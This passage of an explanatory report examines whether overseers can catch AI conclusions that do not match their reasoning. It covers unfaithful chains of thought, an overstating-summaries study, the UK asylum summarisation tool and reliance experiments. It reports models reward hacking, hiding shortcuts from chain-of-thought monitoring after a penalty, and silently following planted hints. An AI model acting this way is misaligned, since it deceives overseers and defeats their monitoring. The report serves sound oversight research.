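Young suggests that training may be responsible. Much of it rewards models for a correct final answer but does not directly reward or penalize their reasoning, so they may learn to give answers that leave out the doubts and influences behind them. This hypothesis fits the experiments with videos of physical events, in which models gave definite answers after expressing doubt in their reasoning, but the study did not test it.

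The reasoning can also sound too sure. Gani and colleagues rated the decisiveness of reasoning from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's accuracy fell from 63% on a set of competition maths problems to 6% on a set of very hard expert questions, but the decisiveness of its reasoning fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. An overseer who read the reasoning behind a wrong answer might well have found it reassuring.

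### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

During reinforcement learning, models often find shortcuts, also called reward hacks, which earn a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't work. A developer that sees a model discuss such shortcuts in its chain of thought might want to penalise those passages. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google released in October 2026, reports a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

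*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who counted only these admissions would have seen a modest improvement, even though unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46.

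This was a small run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. One pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But its direction is expected, because a model can avoid a penalty on mentioning shortcuts by either not taking them or not mentioning them.

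A clean chain of thought is therefore good evidence against a mismatch only if training has not rewarded the model for making it look clean. An overseer cannot tell this from the text and has to ask the developer. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy helps keep the chain of thought informative, but it doesn't cover the analysis in a memo, which is part of the model's output. Developers train outputs to satisfy whoever grades them, so training may have rewarded the model for making the analysis that an overseer reads look clean.

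### The dispute over chains of thought as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of a model's answer unless someone has checked it by other means. They set three conditions: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on the steps, and the steps must include everything relevant that affected the answer. One can test the second condition by replacing a step with its opposite and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the step did not affect the answer and does not justify it.

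Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model's answer is right but its stated reasoning is wrong. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction. When researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found it combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues are concerned because other researchers often treat chains of thought as showing what happens inside the model. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought did so, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

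Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count an incomplete account as a false one. A model performs vast numbers of operations at once, so any account of its computation in sentences has to omit most of them. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that a hint test had marked as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when given a larger reasoning budget, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

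This is a fair defence of the models, but it is less useful to an overseer. If the administrator's remark about March decided the outcome, the overseer needs to know that, whether the model misreported its reasons or ran out of space. The reply does suggest that a short chain of thought deserves less trust than a long one from the same model. However, the unfaithful chains in Anthropic's study were longer, which is evidence against treating length as a sign of honesty.

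Others defend chains of thought as useful even when incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls reading them a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and the one by Barez and colleagues. The two positions are consistent, because a chain of thought can fail to explain a model's conclusion and still contain a warning. In Young's cases, words connected with the hint appeared in 88% of the chains of thought but only 33% of the answers, so anyone looking for the hint's influence would have done far better to read the reasoning.

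*SELFDOUBT* (2026) similarly uses chains of thought without assuming that they are a complete account of the model's reasoning. It scores how uncertain an answer is by weighing expressions of doubt against signs of checking. The relevant words differ between models, so the method builds a separate list for each one.

Both positions lead to much the same practical rule. The overseer should take seriously any problem that appears in a chain of thought, since a model is unlikely to invent an objection to its own answer. The absence of a stated problem is weaker evidence that the answer is sound. How much weaker depends on the model, since one scored 25% and another about 90%.

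This evidence may also become scarcer. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so it is unclear how long reading it will remain useful. The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth to do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that training models directly to keep their reasoning informative worked in several settings, including on models whose reasoning had become less informative. The paper leaves open whether the gains would last through further training.

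### Which faults a comparison could reveal

Overseers normally have only the memo. Some can also read the model's chain of thought, though many products show only a summary of it or none of it. The table shows how the faults would look in the scanner memo.

| Fault | Comparing the bottom line with the memo's analysis | Also reading the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis arrives at 34%, but the model writes "likely" by a slip | Reveals it | Reveals it |
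| The user objects to "unlikely", and the model changes only the bottom line | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The model learns that the haulier has no vehicles and leaves this out of the memo | Does not reveal it | Reveals it if the model wrote it down there |
| The model chooses "likely" to please the administrator and picks estimates to fit | Does not reveal it | Reveals it only if the model mentions the reason |
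| The factory has gone bankrupt, and the model doesn't know | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it |

The first two faults are mismatches within the memo, and someone who knows nothing about scanners or hauliers could find them. The omitted haulier is a mismatch only if the chain of thought counts as part of the analysis. Without the chain of thought, the memo is consistent on this point and the overseer has no reason to object. The bankruptcy is a shared error.

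The estimates chosen to please the administrator are the hardest case because they look like honest but optimistic estimates. Asking the model for more detail may only produce more reasons of the same kind. Someone would have to delete her remark about March from the request, run the system several more times and see whether the estimates fall to find out if the remark affected the conclusion.

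## What goes missing when an AI writes the summary

Many overseers receive only a summary of the analysis, and the summary's writer can create a mismatch even when the original analysis and conclusion were both sound. The 2002 white paper on Iraq, for example, left out a warning that was in the classified text. AI systems now write summaries for doctors, civil servants and anyone else who pastes in a long document.

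### Four details that a short summary can lose

Suppose a hospital panel has tried out a new scanner and writes:

> In a six-month trial at two hospitals, the new scanner found more small tumours than the old one in patients under 60. It did no better in patients with metal implants. One of our three radiologists thinks the extra staff training explains the difference. We conclude that the scanner probably improves detection in younger patients without implants.

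The conclusion is a fair reading of the evidence. An AI system then condenses the passage to "The new scanner improves tumour detection." Nothing in that sentence is invented, but it leaves out four details.

| Detail lost | What the panel wrote | Who might be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of scope | The benefit appeared in patients under 60 | A clinic whose patients are mostly in their seventies |
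| Exception | No benefit for patients with metal implants | A doctor choosing a scan for someone with a hip replacement |
| Dissent | One radiologist in three credits the training | A manager who could pay for the training alone |
| Hedge | The scanner "probably" helps | A finance director deciding whether to wait for more results |

Lack of space only partly excuses these omissions. "The new scanner probably finds more small tumours in under-60s without implants" is twelve words instead of six, and it keeps everything except the dissent.

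A longer summary can be harder to fault. If the AI system writes a full paragraph about the trial but leaves the implants out of both the evidence and the conclusion, an overseer who compares the two will find no mismatch. The exception appears only in the panel's original text.

The losses also build up when people summarise summaries. If each of the four details has an 80% chance of surviving each time, the chance that all four survive is about 41% (0.8⁴) after one summary and about 17% after two. These figures assume that the details survive independently, which is unlikely, since a very short summary tends to lose them all at once.

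### How often AI summaries overstate research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the texts they came from. Ten models summarised abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers, from a set of 200 taken from leading science and medical journals. Some models also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways of making a claim broader:

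- turning a result about particular or counted people into a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- turning a past-tense result into a present-tense fact, so that coffee "did not" cause extra heartbeats in a trial becomes coffee "does not" cause them;
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

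The table shows the share of texts with at least one broad claim, for the 100 medical abstracts. Of the original abstracts, 20% already had one, so only the excess over 20% is due to the models.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
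| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Some of the study's ratios look more dramatic than these percentages because they compare odds. The odds of a broad claim were about 39 times as high in LLaMA 3.3's summaries as in the original abstracts, but the percentage was only about four and a half times as high. The study also found no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the originals. This is weak reassurance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its rate was double the originals' and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

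Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim across the models, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test this. Alternatively, models asked for accuracy may write fuller summaries. A summary was counted as broad if it contained even one broad claim, so a summary with more claims had more chances to be counted. Asking the models to work step by step made no clear difference overall.

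Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly responsible, because the people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%, but many chat products don't let users change that setting.

The rates measure changes in wording, and some of the changes are harmless. For example, the summary of a sentence about weight-loss surgery changed "was associated" to "is associated" but kept the comparison and the group of patients. The researchers did not test how many of the changes would mislead a reader. A separate study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular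 events" differently. A scientist who approves a summary may therefore not foresee how a patient will interpret it.

Human experts did better than the models at summarizing the full articles. Summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest that specialists write for other doctors, made broad claims about as often as the articles themselves. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, as in the digest's. University press offices have reasons to exaggerate, so their summaries might have done less well against the models. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to the best current systems.

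### What a distorted summary does to expert readers

Medical researchers have studied overstatement in abstracts written by people, and they call it spin. Spin means presenting a trial's results so that the treatment looks better than the evidence supports, for example by stressing a secondary result when the main one showed no clear benefit. It matters because clinicians and policymakers often rely on abstracts instead of reading the full text, according to *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*.

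In 2014 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published SPIIN, a randomised trial of how spin affects readers. They took abstracts from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, prepared versions with and without spin, and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one or the other. The clinicians included trial investigators and people who had written trial reports, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, so they knew this kind of evidence well.

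Those who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The uncertainty range is 0.07 to 1.35 points, so the effect could be very small. These readers also rated the trial as less rigorous and said they were more interested in reading the full article. They may have sensed a problem with the trial even though they rated the treatment more highly.

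Greater interest in the full article may not protect readers, because expressing interest on a questionnaire takes much less effort than reading a paper. There is also little evidence on how spin affects readers. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, covered 35 reports, and only two of them examined this.

Opening the paper may not help if the reader goes straight to its conclusion. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of heart and circulation trials whose main results were not statistically significant. It found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts and 54% of the main texts, so a reader would often have had to work from the results to avoid it. An AI system that faithfully summarised such a conclusion would repeat the spin, and Peters and Chin-Yee would have counted the summary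 as accurate, because they judged summaries against the original text.

### The UK's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses AI summaries when deciding whether people can stay in the country as refugees. Caseworkers have to study the transcript of each claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses it. The tool runs on GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool.

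ChatGPT-4o was one of the worst performers on medical abstracts, but that is only a loose guide to how it handles interviews under different instructions. Losing a hedge could still harm a claimant. Suppose a claimant says, "I think they arrested me in March, but I was ill and lost track of time", and the summary gives the date of arrest as March. If a court document later shows April, a caseworker who remembers the summary may decide that the claimant is unreliable. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that much of a model's training data is in English and comes from Western sources, which increases the risk of misinterpreting people whose first language is not English.

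#### The pilot

The Home Office tested the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. Caseworkers logged 334 cases handled with the tool and 95 without it. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports that caseworkers using the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it.

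Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9% because the summaries were inaccurate or missing information. When an MP later asked about error rates, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, gave the same figure in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (2026).

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. However, the caseworkers using the tool had received only summaries that specialists had already approved, so the pilot could not show how receiving one of the faulty 9% would affect a caseworker's decisions. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

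Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the main survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Six people (23%) were not fully confident in its contents.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each piece of information came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said the tool saved them little time as a result. Anyone who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source. Omissions were harder to find because nothing in the summary prompted a search.

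#### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026. Most of what is known about its performance since then comes from parliamentary questions by two MPs and from freedom of information requests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The remaining 19 are unexplained.

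Summaries that fail or that a reviewer flags go to a second review. The specialists gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 failed it, which is 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group considers both 15% and 22% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The comparison is shaky because the specialists appear to have used different tests in the pilot and after the rollout.

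In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. Under the current scheme, a summary fails if a specialist judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary.

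A specialist might fail a summary with a glaring omission as useless, but subtler omissions could pass. Suppose a claimant describes years of harassment and mentions once that an official threatened to kill her if she returned. A summary that covered the harassment accurately but left out the threat could still be useful for getting to know the case and consistent with the transcript. It could pass the check without the fact that matters most to her claim, so the 22% may understate how often the summaries have serious omissions.

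The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced. Open Rights Group estimates that 0.3% of them were checked, based on roughly 70,000 cases between April and July. The true share would be higher if many of those cases had no AI summary.

A sample of 203 summaries is enough to give a rough failure rate. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. But checking 0.3% of summaries does almost nothing to protect individual claimants, because specialists would see only three in every thousand faulty ones.

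Caseworkers can report bad summaries by email, but Illingworth found that the inbox had received only seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 15%, even 10,000 summaries in that time would include 1,500 bad ones. Caseworkers presumably either miss most of the faults or don't bother to report them.

#### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office replies that the summary is only an aid. Norris told Parliament the day after the tool went live that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted to support it. If caseworkers read everything carefully, they should find whatever the summary omits.

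Illingworth sees a conflict between this rule and the time saving. The 23 minutes came from reviewing transcripts, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, because a caseworker may read a long interview faster once they know roughly what it contains. The tool is also meant to help people refamiliarise themselves with a case, so some of the saving may come from not rereading the transcript.

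Still, the pilot relied on caseworkers' own records of their time, and its results do not include how much of each transcript they read. A caseworker reading a third faster, with a summary in mind, could easily miss a detail the summary left out. The regular check might not reveal this, because it covers whether the caseworker considered the evidence but, according to Illingworth, not the summary.

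Claimants are best able to spot an omission because they know what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it has used AI. According to EIN, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that parts of this practice are probably unlawful, especially where applicants are not informed.

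Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. It calculates that monthly initial asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, so the 23 minutes saved per transcript have not yet led to more decisions overall. The fall doesn't show that the summaries slowed caseworkers down, because staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect the number of decisions.

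### Summaries of a model's hidden reasoning

AI companies add another summary when they hide a model's chain of thought and show users a condensed version. OpenAI did this with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Anthropic followed with its Claude 4 models in May 2025, using a smaller model to condense the longest chains of thought and showing the rest in full. Users may believe they are reading the model's reasoning when they are reading another model's summary of it.

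There is a reasonable argument for showing users a summary instead of the original chain of thought. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the original for signs of trouble, which works only if the company has not trained the model to make it presentable. It also did not want to show users unpolished text that might contain something objectionable, or give competitors the full reasoning. A summary lets a company leave the original alone and still show users something. Google's accidental penalty led a model to stop mentioning many of its shortcuts, which suggests the concern about training is justified.

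A summary can leave out the remark an overseer needs. In Young's anatomy example, a model's reasoning supported option A, but the model followed an answer key that gave C. A short summary might plausibly read, "The model considers the structure of the airways and settles on C." It would contain no false statement, but by omitting the answer key it would suggest that the anatomy supported C.

In Young's study, 88% of the chains of thought contained hint-related words, compared with 33% of the answers. As a rough illustration, if summaries kept those words in only half of the cases where the reasoning contained them, 44% of summaries would include them. An overseer reading the summaries would then lose most of the advantage of reading the reasoning instead of just the answer.

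Summaries can also introduce faults that the reasoning doesn't have. A summariser might turn a passing thought into a firm conclusion, so that the reasoning seems to contradict the answer when it doesn't. An overseer who saw only the summary and the answer could not tell whether the summariser or the model that gave the answer had made the mistake.

When OpenAI and Anthropic introduced these summaries, they did not say how often the summaries leave out a doubt or an outside influence. The findings on science abstracts and asylum interviews are a reason for caution, but they come from different material and, in most cases, older models. Outsiders can't measure the losses directly without the original chains of thought, but they could run a similar test on open-weight models, whose reasoning anyone can see. They would plant hints, have another model summarise the reasoning, and count how many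 mentions of the hints remain. The result would depend on the summariser and its instructions, so it would give only a rough idea of what a company's own summaries leave out.

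## Whether people notice a mismatch when the reasoning is shown

Showing overseers the reasoning behind a misleading conclusion may lead more of them to examine that reasoning, but they still have to notice what is wrong with it. In several experiments, people who were shown the reasoning missed plain faults. Seeing it also tended to make them more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

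### Accepting more advice and judging it better

Suppose an overseer receives 100 memos, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a faulty conclusion. She may get better at telling the two kinds apart, which psychologists call discrimination. Or she may challenge fewer memos of both kinds because her criterion, the amount of suspicion she needs before she objects, has risen.

The hit rate (the share of faulty memos she challenges) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound memos she challenges) distinguish these changes.

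| | At first | Criterion changes | Discrimination improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty memos challenged, out of 20 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Sound memos challenged, out of 80 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 66 | 74 | 82 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The usual measure of discrimination, d′, converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve and subtracts the false-alarm position from the hit position. Her initial hit rate of 50% converts to 0 and her initial false-alarm rate of 30% to −0.52, so her d′ is about 0.5 at first. Someone who challenged faulty and sound memos equally often would score zero.

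When only her criterion changes, she makes eight more correct decisions because most of the memos are sound, but she lets through 14 faulty memos instead of 10. If half the memos were faulty, the same change would lower her share of correct decisions from 60% to about 58%. If a study reports only accuracy, an overseer who has become more trusting can therefore seem to have become better at telling faulty memos from sound ones.

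Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether the prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable. An AI system gave a verdict on each listing and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only that verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, or separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or all of these.

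People followed 67.8% of the AI's correct verdicts with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest, but they also overrode fewer of its wrong verdicts (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Their ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, measured by d′, was about 0.31 with the plainest display and 0.38 with the richest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but agreeing with the AI every time would have scored 75%.

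Each person saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the drop in overriding is uncertain, and the richer displays may have done no harm. But the experiment found no evidence that they helped people find the AI's mistakes.

### Contradictions in plain view

The photograph and specification verdicts on the cars sometimes conflicted. Showing people the conflict made almost no difference to what they did, whether the overall verdict was right or wrong. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct verdicts that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong ones that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%.

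It was reasonable for participants to ignore conflicts between the two verdicts, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. The participants' mistake was to find agreement reassuring. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same error twice. A single AI system writing a memo could likewise repeat an error in two paragraphs.

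An explanation that contradicts its own answer is much better evidence of a fault. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, which the participants did not know. The researchers had used ChatGPT to prepare 12 explanations of wrong answers, and three happened to contradict the answer they were meant to support.

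One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's answer was yes, but it then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Another answer was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the figures in the explanation were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

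People followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradiction therefore changed the outcome for only about one in six of the people who would otherwise have followed the answer. With no explanation, people followed wrong answers about 73% of the time, so contradictory explanations reduced reliance only slightly compared with giving none. Participants still rated the contradictory explanations 5.1 out of 7 on average for how well they justified the answer.

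These figures are the closest available measurement of how often readers notice a mismatch, but they are rough. They come from three questions, which may have differed in other ways because the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. Some people may also have noticed the contradiction and kept the answer anyway. The explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge, and Kim and colleagues expected that most people could spot the problem. A mismatch spread over ten pages would presumably be harder to find. But the participants were answering trivia questions for a few dollars, and an overseer with patients to book has more reason to check a division.

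The rest of the experiment varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, and it made them less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it gave a wrong answer with an explanation. An overseer who would call the factory about a one-line answer may not call after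 reading a page of reasons.

Sources led people to follow more of Theta's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still answered incorrectly, but they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

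### What readers take from the reasoning

A chain of thought might show a reader more about where an answer came from than Theta's short, polished explanations did. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people reading a chain of thought can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on.

Researchers took chains of thought that two open models had written for school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions built this way, picking the one sentence out of four that a later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the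 most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. Education and experience with AI made no clear difference.

One question shows why the task is so hard. In a problem about a man called James who runs 60-metre sprints, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than on the more obvious candidate, an earlier sentence in which the model restated the problem, including the distance. The restatement probably wasn't needed because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself.

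This result is weak evidence about whether people can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow. A reader could fail every one of these questions and still see that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million. The result matters when the overseer wants to know what drove a conclusion, such as whether the estimates in the scanner memo came from delivery records or from the administrator's remark about March. On this evidence, an overseer who judges that from an impression of the chain of thought will do little better than guessing.

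Reasoning can also draw attention away from a sound conclusion. Intelligence reports often pair a narrative of the evidence with the probability of an event. In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann (2007) tested which of the two readers rely on. In one experiment, 87 people, most of them graduate or law students, each read four one-page reports about possible terrorist attacks on American cities. One report contained only the narrative. The other three added an estimate of the harm and a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. Dieckmann matched narratives to probabilities at random.

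Readers of the narrative alone typically put the chance of an attack at about 25%. Adding a stated probability of 1%, 5% or 10% to the report lowered the typical estimate to about 5%, 7% or 15%, respectively. But only 39% of readers gave estimates that rose consistently with the stated figures, and about a third did not rate an attack with a stated 10% chance as more likely than one with a stated 1% chance.

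Readers' estimates were more closely related to how credible and coherent they found the evidence (effect size 1.06) than to the stated probability (0.54). This comparison probably overstates the narrative's influence. The stated probabilities covered only a narrow range, and a stated probability of 60% might have had more influence. Readers also rated the evidence after giving their estimates, so some may have found it credible because they already thought the attack was likely.

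Readers who were better with numbers made more use of the stated probability, while those who were weaker relied more on the story. From the lower to the upper quartile of number skill, the effect of the stated probability became about seven times as strong, and the effect of the story roughly halved. *The Use of narrative evidence and explicit likelihood by decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) reports the same division between readers in two studies. Even the weaker group could use the stated probability when no story came with it.

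In an experiment in Dieckmann's dissertation, 305 members of the public each read one report, with or without the narrative, and rated the risk from 0 to 10. Without the narrative, raising the stated likelihood from about 5% to 20% raised the average rating from 4.1 to 5.0. With the narrative, the rating rose only from 5.0 to 5.3, though the difference between those two increases could be due to chance. Including the narrative raised the rating about as much as the higher likelihood did, and people found reports with the narrative more useful.

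Later work suggests that the effect depends on what researchers ask. *The narrative bias revisited* found that narratives most strongly affected non-numerical ratings of risk, while people's probability estimates mainly followed the statistics. But the non-numerical rating was also the best predictor of what people intended to do. An administrator could read a memo that correctly gives delivery by March a 34% chance, repeat that figure if asked, and still book the patients because the paragraphs about the factory, customs and the haulier all sounded encouraging.

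### Analysts who kept the analysis and cut the recommendation

Most people in these experiments were amateurs at the task. Professionals may treat an AI's reasoning differently, and a field study in a university's security operations centre gives some idea of how. The centre's analysts, mostly students it had trained, investigate alerts about possible network intrusions and close each alert, or ticket, with a written report.

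*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that two of the researchers built after joining the centre as analysts. The system gathers records from the centre's tools, then drafts a report with evidence, a verdict and a recommendation. Over about three months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

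| What the analysts did | Tickets, out of 108 |
|---|---|
| Reused the draft's text, in whole or in part | 98 |
| Kept its verdict | 72 |
| Cut its recommended action | 34 |
| Deleted its stated uncertainty | 26 |

Analysts who cut the AI's recommendation kept nearly as much of its text as those who left it in. They accepted its account of the evidence but made the decision themselves. The analysts rejected about a third of the AI's verdicts, but measuring only how much of its text they kept would suggest that they trusted it almost completely.

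The AI called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless, often for a good reason that the AI could not have known. Fifteen of these were the same kind of alert, which fires when a device connects to a service that opens a tunnel into the network. That looks suspicious in isolation, but students at this university run their own devices and routinely set up such tunnels. The analysts knew this, but the information was not in any of the tools the AI could consult.

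In at least one case, an analyst also rejected a draft with a visible mismatch. The alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background information. The AI reported the malware as if it had been found on the computer, although it wrote in the same draft that a search of the computer had found no matching activity. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

It is hard to say whether these analysts were good at telling malicious alerts from harmless ones or just reluctant to raise an alarm. In all seven cases where the two verdicts were directly opposed, the AI had called the alert malicious and the analyst called it harmless. No analyst added an action that the AI had not recommended. Either knowing the network well or preferring to close tickets would produce this pattern, and since most alerts are harmless, both would usually lead to the right answer. Nobody independently checked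 who was right, and the analysts chose which tickets to give to the AI.

This kind of editing can also create a mismatch for the next reader. Suppose an analyst keeps the AI's evidence of an unexplained tunnel, deletes the sentence expressing doubt, and files the alert as harmless without noting that such tunnels are common on campus. The verdict is probably correct, but the report omits the reason for it, so a manager who read the report carefully would be right to question the verdict.

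The analysts were slow to accept the drafts. They used the system on only three tickets in the first four weeks, because it reported search results in its own words and they could not tell whether it had made them up. The researchers then had the system attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts used it on the other 105 tickets after that, and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those tickets. Other things changed over the same months, so the screenshots may not explain all of the increase. They resemble the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment, with the advantage that readers can see them without clicking. A screenshot lets a reader confirm a piece of evidence quickly, but it doesn't show whether the verdict follows from that evidence.

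### Judging before seeing the AI's conclusion

If people judge advice poorly once they have seen it, an alternative is to have them decide before they see it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a simple procedure of this kind, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer stands.
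3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

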